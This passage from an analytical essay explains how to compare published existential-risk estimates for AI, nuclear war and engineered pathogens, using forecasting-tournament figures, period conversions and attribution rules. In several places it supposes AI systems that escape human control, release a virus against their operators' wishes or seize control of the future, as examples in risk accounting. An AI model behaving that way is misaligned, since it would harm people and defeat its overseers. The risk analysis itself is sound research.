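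Restating an estimate in terms of a different outcome requires a conditional probability that the source often doesn't give. Before choosing a number, the reader should write that probability out in words, such as "the chance that a nuclear war which kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill everyone". It must apply to the same technology as the original figure. Since nobody knows it precisely, it should stay a range throughout the calculation.

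For example, the nuclear specialists put catastrophe at 8%, and the superforecasters put AI extinction at 0.38%. If the specialists' own extinction figure weren't available, it could be estimated from the tournament, where the expert and superforecaster forecasts imply that between about 2% and 10% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. That puts nuclear extinction between roughly 0.15% and 0.8%. Although 8% looks far bigger than 0.38%, the AI figure falls inside this range, so the two numbers don't show which risk is larger.

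The comparison with AI is clearer for engineered pathogens than for nuclear weapons. The superforecasters' 0.8% chance of an engineered-pathogen catastrophe and their extinction-to-catastrophe ratio of 0.0125 imply a 0.01% chance of extinction. Even if the true ratio were ten times as high, the chance of extinction would be 0.1%, still well below their 0.38% for AI.

A p(doom) needs the same treatment, and the range is often wider. If someone puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, and extinction could account for 20% to 90% of that, the comparable figure is 2% to 9%. The remaining 1% to 8% covers futures in which people survive but never recover what they lost. An extinction-only comparison leaves those futures out, so the reader should report their probability separately, beside the result.

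## Match the periods and the assumptions about the future

Two figures for the same outcome may cover different periods, such as a single year and the years up to 2100. One may also be conditional on someone building advanced AI, while the other includes the chance that nobody does. The standard formula for converting between periods works well for asteroids but very badly for AI, so using it on both can reverse the forecasters' own ranking of the two risks.

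### From one year to a century

Suppose that a disaster has probability *p* in every year that humanity reaches without one. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*. Getting through two years means surviving the first and then the second, which has probability (1 − *p*)^2, and getting through *n* years has probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the disaster happens at some point in those *n* years is whatever remains, which is the formula that turned Stern's 0.1% a year into 9.5% a century:

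P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Solving for *p* turns a long-run probability back into an annual rate:

*p* = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/*n*)

For small risks, P is very close to *n* × *p*, so 0.01% a year is almost exactly 1% a century. The approximation fails at higher rates. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, while *n* × *p* gives 100%.

The derivation uses the same *p* for every year. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains when that is reasonable. Our species has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural hazards. If natural risk were 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion, so the real rate must be far lower. Ord applies this argument only to natural risks, and assumes they haven't been growing. He doesn't expect human-made risks to stay constant. He thinks that at a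 risk of 1 in 6 a century, the present period can last only a handful of centuries before humanity either fails or brings the risk down.

Even if the annual risk is constant, uncertainty about its value changes the probability for the century. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2% expects 1% on average. A known annual risk of 1% would give a 63% chance of disaster over the century, but this person's probability is about 43%, which is half of the 87% that a 2% annual risk would give. Each year without a disaster makes the lower rate more likely, so the annual risk this person should expect keeps falling, although the true rate never changes.

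### Where the constant rate fails

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a direct test, because participants gave separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table spreads the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, evenly over the 78 years from the end of 2022. It then compares the result for the first eight years with the same group's forecasts for 2030.

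| Outcome and risk source | Stated for 2100 | Constant rate implies for 2030 | Stated for 2030 | Implied ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, natural hazards other than pathogens | 0.0043% | 0.00044% | 0.0004% | 1.1 |
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.0076% | 0.001% | 7.6 |
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 0.039% | 0.0001% | 390 |
| Global catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.42% | 0.5% | 0.8 |
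| Global catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 0.22% | 0.01% | 22 |

The formula is nearly exact for natural hazards but wrong by a factor of 390 for extinction by AI. Much of the forecasters' argument was about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time, and AI can't cause extinction before it is built. Nuclear weapons already exist, which fits the nearly constant rate for nuclear catastrophe.

It is less clear why the rate for nuclear extinction should rise. The superforecasters expected only about 5% more warheads in 2040 than in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and that increase is much too small to explain the rise. They may have had new kinds of weapon in mind. People giving probabilities as small as 0.001% may also have been mostly choosing between round numbers.

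For a smaller nuclear event, the annual rate falls over time instead. The superforecasters gave a 1.5% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024 and a 4% chance by 2030, or roughly 0.7% a year at first and 0.4% a year afterwards. One team reported that some forecasters spread the probability evenly over time, while others considered the period up to the end of 2024 unusually dangerous because of the war in Ukraine and tension between China and the United States. The forecast annual rate for nuclear weapons therefore falls, stays nearly flat or rises depending on how many deaths the question requires.

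With forecasts for several dates, we can drop the assumption of one rate for the whole century. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, keeps the rate constant only between one forecast date and the next. The probability of getting from 2030 to 2050 without the disaster is the probability of reaching 2050 without it divided by the probability of reaching 2030 without it, so the annual rate between those dates is

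*p* = 1 − [(1 − P₂₀₅₀) ÷ (1 − P₂₀₃₀)]^(1/20)

Clancy applied this to forecasts that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. The tournament's biosecurity specialists gave 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. That works out to an annual rate of 0.18% up to 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050, and 0.05% after that. Spreading the 10.25% evenly would give less than 4% by 2050, so a constant rate understates the specialists' 2050 forecast, the opposite of its error for AI. Clancy calls the pattern weak evidence because there were only 14 of these specialists and most of the changes are small compared with the spread of opinion.

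The same calculation for AI extinction gives no standard pattern to borrow, because the AI specialists put the most dangerous years between 2030 and 2050 and the superforecasters put them after 2050. The superforecasters' annual rate rises from about 0.00001% before 2030 to 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.007% after that. The specialists' rate starts at 0.0025%, rises to 0.054%, and falls back to 0.039% over the same periods. Track records can't settle this disagreement, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk.

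### The ranking depends on the date

The risks grow at different speeds, so whether AI or nuclear war is the larger danger depends on the end date, as well as on the choice between extinction and catastrophe. These are the median extinction forecasts from each group of specialists for its own field.

| Group and risk source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
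| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI specialists, AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear specialists, nuclear weapons | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters considered nuclear extinction ten times as likely as AI extinction by 2030. They considered AI extinction three times as likely as nuclear extinction by 2050, and five times as likely by 2100. The two groups of specialists' estimates for AI and nuclear extinction are equal for 2030, but the AI estimate is much higher for the later dates.

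The order of the specialists' forecasts of global catastrophe also depends on the date. Nuclear specialists gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, and AI specialists gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by then, but for 2050 the figures were 3.4% and 5%. Superforecasters considered nuclear catastrophe more likely than AI catastrophe at all three dates, though the ratio fell from 50 to about two.

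The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030. A reader who had only their AI figure for 2100 and their nuclear figure for 2030 could conclude the opposite. Using the constant rate to convert the AI figure to 2030 gives 0.039%, compared with 0.001% for nuclear weapons, which would make AI 39 times as likely to cause extinction by that date.

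### Estimates that assume advanced AI

A risk estimate that assumes advanced AI will be built leaves out the chance that it won't be. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his 10% estimate for AI can be split into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. Comparing the 20% with his 3.3% for engineered pandemics, which has no such condition, would make AI look six times as risky instead of three times.

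In a follow-up survey, the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour or that transform the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same people's median for AI extinction in the tournament, without the assumption, was 0.225%. The AI specialists' median was 6% with the assumption and 2% without it, but only 23 specialists answered with the assumption and 21 without it.

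Hadshar reads this as a more than fourfold increase in the superforecasters' AI risk. Some of the increase may come from the wording. The tournament question was about the probability that AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. The follow-up question was about the probability of "human extinction" once AGI had arisen, and it didn't mention a cause, so taken literally it includes extinction from any cause, such as nuclear war. The follow-up's medians of 1% and 6% are exactly the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes by 2100, with no assumption about AGI. Both sets of medians come from somewhat different groups of people, and respondents may well have understood the follow-up as a question about AI. But on a literal reading, the survey gives no clear evidence that assuming AGI raises the risk of extinction.

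Two people who both give a probability "if we get advanced AI" may also mean different things by advanced AI. The AI specialists' median was 6% when the survey's condition was AGI and 3% when it was "transformative AI", which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual high by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median was 1% under both conditions.

An estimate for another technology can depend on AI even if nobody mentions it. Clancy wanted the risk of an engineered pandemic in a world that AI has not transformed and that has not already ended in some other way. From the tournament forecasts, he calculated that the experts gave about a 30% chance that the world would stop meeting those conditions by 2100. He assumed that no pandemic could happen after that, so he divided the biosecurity specialists' 10.25% by the remaining 70%, which gives a risk of 14.6%.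 The superforecasters thought such a change was much less likely, so the same correction raises their estimate only from 4% to 4.16%.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that a transformed world has no pandemics. If advanced AI made pathogens easier to design and the risk after the transformation were 20%, the same 10.25% would imply a risk of only about 6% in the untransformed world. The correction would then lower the figure instead of raising it.

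### Earlier dates for advanced AI

The tournament's forecasts date from October 2022, and many people who follow AI now expect AGI considerably sooner than they did then. To see what that does to a forecast for 2100, let *q* be the probability of AGI by 2070, *a* the probability of extinction if it arrives by then, and *b* the probability if it doesn't. The overall probability is

P = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

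If a forecaster holds the superforecasters' median views, with P at 0.225% and *a* at 1%, and thinks *b* is close to zero, then *q* must be about 22%. Raising *q* to 50% increases the overall risk to 0.5%, and raising it to 90% increases the risk to 0.9%. For a forecaster with the AI specialists' medians, *q* would start at about 33%, and raising it to 90% would increase the overall risk from 2% to 5.4%.

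Even if the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their estimate would rise only to 1%, half of what the AI specialists gave without that assumption. The groups therefore disagree mainly about what happens after advanced AI arrives, and faster progress alone should not bring their estimates together.

The calculation holds *a* fixed, but there are reasons to think it would change. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070, was 3%, so they placed most of the danger after 2100. If AGI comes in 2035 instead of 2065, the world spends thirty more years with it before 2100 and has less time to prepare. Ord pointed out reasons to expect a lower *a*: language models have absorbed a great deal about human values and are not inherently agents. But he thought people would probably build powerful agents out of them anyway.

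Earlier expected dates for AGI matter most for the 2030 forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.0001% for AI extinction makes sense only if dangerous AI before 2030 is close to impossible. Suppose someone now gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before then and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance that extinction follows by the end of 2030. Their estimate would be 0.001%, the same as the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons. The 2030 ranking, which puts the risk from nuclear war ten times above that from AI, is therefore the least secure in the table. AI's lead for 2100 should have grown.

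### Will people respond to the danger?

Forecasts also depend on assumptions about how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. In *The Precipice*, Ord wrote that his figures allow for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they escalate, and that they would have been substantially higher had he assumed business as usual. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expected us to remove in time. Taken literally, this means a total existential risk of 1 in 3 without those efforts and 1 in 6 with them. The comparison doesn't break the risk down by technology, so his AI figure under business as usual could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the difference came from AI, to about 27%, if all of it did.

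Beard and colleagues read published estimates as generally making no allowance for the likely response to a risk, so a reader may well be comparing an estimate that includes the response with one that doesn't. Suppose two technologies each carry a 10% risk under business as usual, and the likely response would halve either risk. If one forecaster publishes 10% for the first technology and another publishes 5% for the second, the first looks twice as dangerous, although the risks are identical.

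The assumption about existing work can also change people's priorities. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. But in the closing survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. These are judgements about money, not probability, but they suggest that participants prioritised AI partly because others were already spending so little on it.

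A published warning can also change the risk it describes. In an invented case, the risk is 20% if nobody is alarmed, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough work to cut the risk by half a point. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the risk falls to 10% and the forecast looks exaggerated. If the forecaster anticipates this and publishes 10%, people do less and the risk is 15%. The only forecast that stays correct after people respond to it is 13.3%, the solution to *x* = 20 − 0.5*x*. Nobody knows how strongly people will actually react, and most individual estimates are probably too obscure to have much effect. But when governments take up a risk because of such estimates, the risk if nobody acts differs from the risk after people respond, and a forecaster has to choose which to estimate.

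Warnings can also backfire. Wiblin and colleagues, citing Ord's book, say that an anti-bioweapons treaty directly inspired Japan's bioweapons programme in the Second World War. The reasoning was that if Western powers felt the need to outlaw such weapons, they must be especially good to have.

Because of these effects, it matters why an estimate has changed. Ord gave two reasons for lowering his view of climate risk. The first was that projected emissions had fallen, partly because of people's efforts. Such efforts lower a forecast of what will happen, but they don't show that an older business-as-usual estimate was wrong. The second was new evidence about how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The UN's climate panel narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme warming less likely at any level of emissions, so business-as-usual estimates should come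 down too.

Responses to a risk can also be weaker than a forecaster allowed for. Biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of spending after COVID-19, followed by neglect. Ord found that the burst never came, and that spending to protect against future pandemics was weak in Britain and weaker in the United States. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war partly reflected the arsenals of the time, since he knew of no scientifically established way that an all-out war with those arsenals could cause extinction. By 2024 he thought stockpiles would most likely grow, because the main treaty limiting American and Russian weapons was due to expire in February 2026.

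### Putting two estimates on the same period and assumptions

It is usually best to convert the figure for the longer period to the shorter one. A probability for 2100 is an upper limit on the probability for 2050, whatever happens to the annual rate in between. Extending a 2050 figure to 2100 gives only a lower limit, unless one adds assumptions about years that the forecaster may never have considered.

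An upper limit is sometimes enough to compare estimates for different periods. Joseph Carlsmith gave a 5% probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and Ord gave 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a hundred years from 2020. However the nuclear risk varies from decade to decade, Ord's figure for the years to 2070 can't be above 0.1%, so Carlsmith's AI figure is at least 50 times as high. Doubling Ord's figure, as a rough allowance for business as usual, still leaves a factor of 25.

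If the limit doesn't settle the matter, the reader can look for a forecast by the same people for an intermediate date and apply Clancy's formula to it. If there isn't one, the reader can check whether the ranking stays the same under at least two patterns, one with a constant rate and one with most of the risk late in the period.

Old estimates also need adjusting for the years that have passed. The 2008 Oxford survey gave a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war before 2100 and a 5% chance from superintelligent AI. At a constant rate, the risk over the remaining 74 years would be 0.8% from nuclear war and 4% from AI. But if the respondents saw almost no danger from AI before the 2020s, nearly all of the 5% would remain.

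Conditional figures are harder to compare because the condition has to apply to both risks. If the AI estimate is conditional on AGI by 2070, the nuclear estimate must be too, which could raise or lower it. One of the tournament's teams wrote that AI might make a nuclear first strike more feasible, make it less feasible, or make little difference to deterrence. It is generally easier to remove the condition by multiplying the estimate by the condition's probability, then adding the probability that the condition fails and the catastrophe happens anyway. Someone who accepts Ord's 20% but thinks smarter-than-human AI has an 80% chance of arriving this century gets 16%, plus whatever risk comes from weaker systems.

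Some figures can't be converted. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one version of the extinction question asked about the next hundred years and another set no deadline. An answer to the second could refer to this century or to the next thousand years, so the share of the risk that falls before 2100 can't be calculated from it. A conditional estimate can't be converted either if the reader has no view on how likely the condition is. A comparison also fails when the gap between two figures is smaller than the uncertainty about timing or response. If one source gives 3% for 2100 and another gives 2% for 2050, and neither states how much prevention it assumes, a modest change in the assumed timing or prevention could reverse their order.

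## Decide which technology a shared disaster belongs to

Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus and release it, and a tenth of humanity dies. Forecasters who predict the same outcome over the same period, and agree on the probability of this attack, could still publish different figures for AI and engineered pandemics, because they could count the disaster under either technology or both.

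AI could kill people through a pandemic or a nuclear war, but lists of separate risks make this easy to overlook. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which AI experts and public figures signed, puts extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to Hadshar, when forecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed how AI might cause a catastrophe, they named bioweapons, nuclear weapons, nanobots, attacks on supply chains and novel technologies.

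An AI-designed pandemic and a nuclear war started by an AI error are shared pathways, because each involves two technologies that usually have separate rows in a table of risks. A forecaster needs an attribution rule to decide which row each one goes in, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four attribution rules

The simplest rule is to count each disaster under the immediate cause of death. The terrorists' virus would count as a pandemic, whoever or whatever designed it, and a nuclear war would count as a nuclear war even if faulty software started it. Investigators could usually establish the immediate cause, and most disasters would have only one. The rule works less well for AI, because software has to act through something else. If an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone with a virus, the extinction would be counted under pandemics. The row for AI would contain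 only disasters that involved no other technology on the list.

Counting by initiating cause puts a disaster under the technology that comes first in the chain of events, so the AI-designed virus and the AI-triggered war both move to AI. This is useful for prevention, because stopping the first step stops everything after it. But a chain of events has no natural beginning, so anyone using the rule has to decide how far back to go and which kinds of cause to ignore. The terrorists wanted to kill people before they opened the AI system, and the system was trained on published biology research. A false alarm from an AI early-warning system would be most dangerous if two governments were already in a crisis.

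A forecaster can avoid the choice by counting a disaster under every technology involved in it. This suits specialists who want to know about every disaster involving their field. But the same disaster then appears in several rows, so adding the rows overstates the total. The forecaster also needs to set a minimum level of involvement. Otherwise the virus would count under AI just because one of the terrorists had used a chatbot to translate a paper.

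That minimum can matter a great deal. In the comments on a play-money prediction market, *Will an AI system design a pathogen which leads WHO to declare* an emergency by July 2030, one user gave a 20% chance that AI would design a pathogen unaided and a 90% chance that it would do so with significant human input. The user then multiplied each by a 10% chance of escape from the laboratory and a 50% chance of enough spread to cause an emergency, getting 1% and 4.5%. These are a stranger's quick guesses, but they differ only because of how much human help the definition allows.

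Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Of the four attribution rules, this is the most useful for deciding what to prevent, because it estimates how many disasters would not happen without a technology's contribution. But it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Clancy cites a 2023 working paper in which Soice and colleagues showed how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could tutor someone in developing bioweapons. Critics objected that the paper didn't compare the models with older tools such as Google. If the terrorists could have found the same instructions with a search engine, AI helped them but wasn't necessary.

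The but-for rule also fails when a disaster has two sufficient causes. If a virus and a nuclear war struck in the same month and either alone would have destroyed civilisation, removing just one would not have prevented the collapse, so the rule attributes it to neither.

Forecasters can apply the but-for rule to a level of risk as well as to a single event. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They also predicted how that risk would change if language models had various capabilities, and the experts expected a substantial increase if models achieved certain test results. As a hypothetical example, if the risk were 1% a year without those capabilities and 3% with them,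 two in every three such epidemics would be due to AI, although nobody would be able to tell which ones.

### The same disasters under each rule

All the numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 10,000 possible versions of the coming century, 180 of which contain a global catastrophe:

- 100 involve AI alone, with no pathogen or nuclear weapon.
- 40 involve a pathogen that people designed with AI and released.
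- 20 involve a pathogen without AI.
- 10 are nuclear wars that start through an AI error.
- 10 are nuclear wars without AI.

The but-for rule also requires knowing what would have happened without AI. Suppose that in 10 of the 40 AI-designed pandemics, the attackers would have made an equally deadly pathogen by other means, and that 2 of the 10 AI-triggered wars would have broken out anyway.

| Attribution rule (invented figures) | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Sum of entries | AI ÷ pathogens |
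|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | 100 | 60 | 20 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Initiating cause | 150 | 20 | 10 | 180 | 7.5 |
| Any involvement | 150 | 60 | 20 | 230 | 2.5 |
| But-for | 138 | 60 | 20 | 218 | 2.3 |

The ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk ranges from 1.7 to 7.5, although every row describes the same 180 disasters. Most of the change comes from the pathogen risk, which is the smaller of the two. Counting disasters by initiating cause instead of immediate cause raises the AI risk from 1% to 1.5% but cuts the pathogen risk from 0.6% to 0.2%, because two thirds of all the pandemics are shared disasters.

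Two sources can also follow different rules. An AI specialist who leaves bioterrorism to the biologists would count 110 disasters (the 100 that involve AI alone and the 10 AI-triggered wars), and a biologist who leaves anything involving AI to the AI specialists would count 20. Each figure is defensible alone, but together they omit all 40 AI-designed pandemics, the second most common kind of disaster in the example.

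### What published questions count

The 2022 tournament worded its pandemic and AI questions differently. The pandemic questions, which Clancy quotes, were about the probability that a pathogen "will be the cause of death" for more than 1% of humanity within five years, so they followed the immediate-cause rule. Genetically engineered pathogens had separate questions from all others, and a virus that people engineered with AI's help would count as engineered. The AI question, as Hadshar quotes it, was whether AI "will cause" extinction. The same virus could count there too, and the forecasters' own list of ways AI could kill suggests that at least some of them counted it.

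This overlap makes the figures harder to add together but easier to rank. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. If the extinction question used the same cause-of-death wording, the 0.01% already includes extinction caused by any virus that AI might help to design. The shared disasters would then account for at most 0.01%, so removing them all from the AI figure would leave at least 0.37%. For the loss of a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 0.8%, so the same subtraction would leave at least 1.33% for AI. AI therefore ranks above engineered pathogens under any of the four rules.

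This reasoning treats the medians as one person's consistent estimates. But the pathogen figures came from a separate survey, in which some forecasters may have left out AI-designed viruses because they had already counted them under AI.

The wording of Metaculus' questions affects which technology a shared disaster belongs to. Forecasters in its *Ragnarök Question Series* estimate the chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". If an AI system designs a virus because terrorists asked it to, it has not obviously failed. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human misuse may begin with a system "working exactly as intended". The virus fits better under the parallel question about catastrophes "due to biotechnology or bioengineered organisms".

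If an AI system designed and released a virus against its operators' wishes, the disaster would fit both the AI and the biotechnology descriptions, and a rule that each catastrophe has one principal cause doesn't settle which to choose. The forecasts were 25% for AI in June 2026 and 23% for biotechnology in July 2025. Leaving aside the gap between the dates, moving slightly more than one percentage point from AI to biotechnology would reverse their order. The title of another question on the site, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), doesn't mention an AI failure, so the terrorists' virus might count there.

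Some play-money markets have more explicit rules. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool, so the terrorists' virus would not count. *If AI wipes out humanity*, a market on which organisation would be to blame, resolves to the developer of the AI system "most causally responsible" for the extinction. If several systems cause it jointly, the market counts every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor, which is close to the but-for rule.

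A rule also needs to rely on evidence that somebody could obtain. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers the years before 2030 and requires either broad scientific consensus and at least two declarations from listed sources, or a credible admission by whoever was responsible. Scientists could look for signs of engineering in a pathogen's genetic sequence. Finding out whether the engineers had used AI would probably take other evidence, such as their computers or a confession. This is a practical advantage of the immediate-cause rule, especially after a catastrophe that has left few investigators.

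#### Estimates by individuals

The label on Ord's row for "unaligned" AI suggests that it leaves out AI in the hands of terrorists, but his book is less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that the row might cover:

- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want
- systems that try to, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious operator
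- systems that follow the values people think they hold instead of the ones they really hold
- systems that do harm as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord focuses on AI seizing control of the future, and mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power among "other threats". The post leaves open whether his 1 in 10 for AI includes these threats, or whether he thought them negligible or just gave them no number. An AI-designed pandemic could therefore count toward that 1 in 10, his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, or both.

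People who state a p(doom) rarely specify a rule either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines the term as a best guess at the probability that AI "causes" an existential catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. The word "Involving" in its title suggests the any-involvement rule, but its summary describes events "resulting from AI", which suggests a stronger causal link.

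Clancy's model counts AI-assisted bioterrorism as a biological danger. He expects AI to make bioweapons easier to build because, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2014 book, the main obstacle so far has been research skill, not access to materials. But he is trying to decide whether to speed up science, and he notes that academic researchers still make most fundamental advances in biology, while a few large laboratories outside academia drive progress in AI. Putting these attacks under biology therefore makes sense for his purpose, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model would miss much of the relevant harm if it did the same.

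### Why shares can add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have long dealt with causes that interact. They use the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. This applies the but-for rule to a population. Smoking and asbestos both cause lung cancer, and each makes the other more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that annual lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people are 10 with neither exposure, 50 with asbestos alone, 100 with smoking alone, and 500 with both.

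Among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, removing smoking would cut deaths from 500 to 50, so 90% are attributable to smoking. Removing asbestos would cut them from 500 to 100, so 80% are attributable to asbestos. Both shares are correct, although they add up to 170%. Of the 500 deaths, 10 would have happened without either exposure, asbestos alone caused 40, smoking alone caused 90, and the two together caused 360. Preventing either exposure would have prevented those 360, so they count towards both shares.

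The same thing happens in the but-for row of the invented table, where the entries sum to 218 because 38 of the 180 disasters (30 pandemics and 8 nuclear wars) needed both AI and another technology. A total above 100% is a mistake only if each disaster is supposed to be counted once, under its principal cause.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, makes the shares add up. Each cause's share is the average of what it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. Smoking adds 90 deaths if introduced first (from 10 to 100) and 450 if introduced after asbestos (from 50 to 500), so its share is 270. Asbestos adds 40 if introduced first and 400 if introduced after smoking, so its share is 220. The two shares total 490, which is all the deaths except the 10 that neither exposure caused.

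Shapley division splits each invented disaster that needed two technologies equally between them. AI gets 100 + 15 + 4 = 119, pathogens get 20 + 10 + 15 = 45, and nuclear war gets 10 + 2 + 4 = 16. The total is 180, and AI's share is 2.6 times that of pathogens.

Splitting shared disasters equally among their causes avoids double counting, which makes it a reasonable way to draw a pie chart. But we still need to know what would have happened without AI, because that is how we found the 30 pandemics to split. The shares also depend on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose those 30 pandemics required both a language model and specialised software for biological design. If these count as two technologies, each of the three causes gets 10, and AI's combined share rises from 15 to 20 even though the attacks are the same.

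A Shapley share also doesn't measure what prevention would achieve. Stopping AI from contributing to any disaster would avert 138 disasters, compared with its Shapley share of 119, and stopping all pathogens would avert 60, compared with their share of 45. Doing both would avert 168 rather than the sum of 198, because 30 pandemics required both AI and a pathogen, and either measure alone would prevent those. Someone choosing between two prevention programmes needs the but-for figures (here, 138 and 60), and someone considering both also needs to know how much the programmes overlap.

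### Risk factors

Some causes make several kinds of disaster more likely without having a row of their own. Ord calls these existential risk factors: situations or events that make an existential catastrophe more likely, or weaken our ability to respond to one, without necessarily being one themselves. The usual example is a war between great powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) explains that such a war could push governments to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund new and more dangerous ones.

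To see how a risk factor fits into a table, suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century. The existential risks are 6% from AI, 3% from pathogens and 1% from nuclear weapons if there is no such war, and 10%, 6% and 4% if there is. These numbers are invented too, and they count each catastrophe once. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 6.8% for AI, 3.6% for pathogens and 1.6% for nuclear weapons, or 12% in total. If a great-power war were impossible, the total would be 10%.

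The possibility of war therefore adds two percentage points to the total, more than the whole row for nuclear weapons. Those two points are already in the other rows, so giving war its own row would count them twice. But a reader who sees only the three technologies might never consider that preventing war could do more good than eliminating nuclear risk. It is better to report a risk factor separately, as a change in the total, than to rank it against the technologies it affects.

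AI can be both a risk source and a risk factor. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even existing and near-term AI could raise other existential risks, for example if competition between powerful states makes international coordination harder, diverts resources from other dangers and increases the chance of armed conflict. They use other researchers' distinction between three kinds of AI risk. Misuse is deliberate harm, such as the terrorists' virus. An accident is unexpected harmful behaviour, such as a false alarm that starts a nuclear war. A structural risk arises when AI "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful".

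Structural risks are the hardest to attribute. If an AI arms race increased the number of nuclear wars from 10 to 13 in every 10,000 possible centuries, nobody could pick out the three extra wars, because each war would have its own crisis and its own decision to fire. Classifying the wars by immediate cause would count all 13 as nuclear, and classifying them by initiating cause would probably do the same. Only a comparison of the rates with and without the arms race would show what AI had contributed.

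The same comparison can also show benefits, which a count of disasters leaves out. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people respond to existential dangers, though they set this aside. Suppose that, in the invented table, AI had also prevented 15 pandemics that would otherwise have been global catastrophes. A world without AI would avoid 138 disasters but suffer those 15, so AI's net contribution would be 123. Even under the but-for rule, then, an estimate of how dangerous AI is can differ from an estimate of how much safer the world would be without it.

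### Comparing figures that state no rule

When neither source gives its attribution rule, a reader can still work out how many disasters would have to move to change the ranking. Let *A* be the probability for AI, *B* the smaller probability for pathogens, and *x* the part of *A* that consists of AI-designed pandemics. If *B* doesn't already include those pandemics, switching to immediate cause changes the two figures to *A* − *x* and *B* + *x*. Pathogens then come out ahead if

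*x* > (*A* − *B*) ÷ 2

Counting AI-designed pandemics under biotechnology instead of AI could make biotechnology the larger risk. With Ord's estimates of 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics, the order would reverse if AI-designed pandemics made up more than 3.3 percentage points, or a third, of his AI risk. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives Metaculus forecasts from September 2023 of 6.16% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.52% for a biotechnology catastrophe, so the order would reverse if more than about 38% of the AI catastrophes worked through pathogens. The required share is always less than half, however large AI's lead. If the biotechnology figure already includes AI-designed pandemics, they only have to be subtracted from the AI figure. The order then reverses if their probability is greater than the difference between the two figures, which is 67% of the AI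 figure for Ord and 75% for Metaculus.

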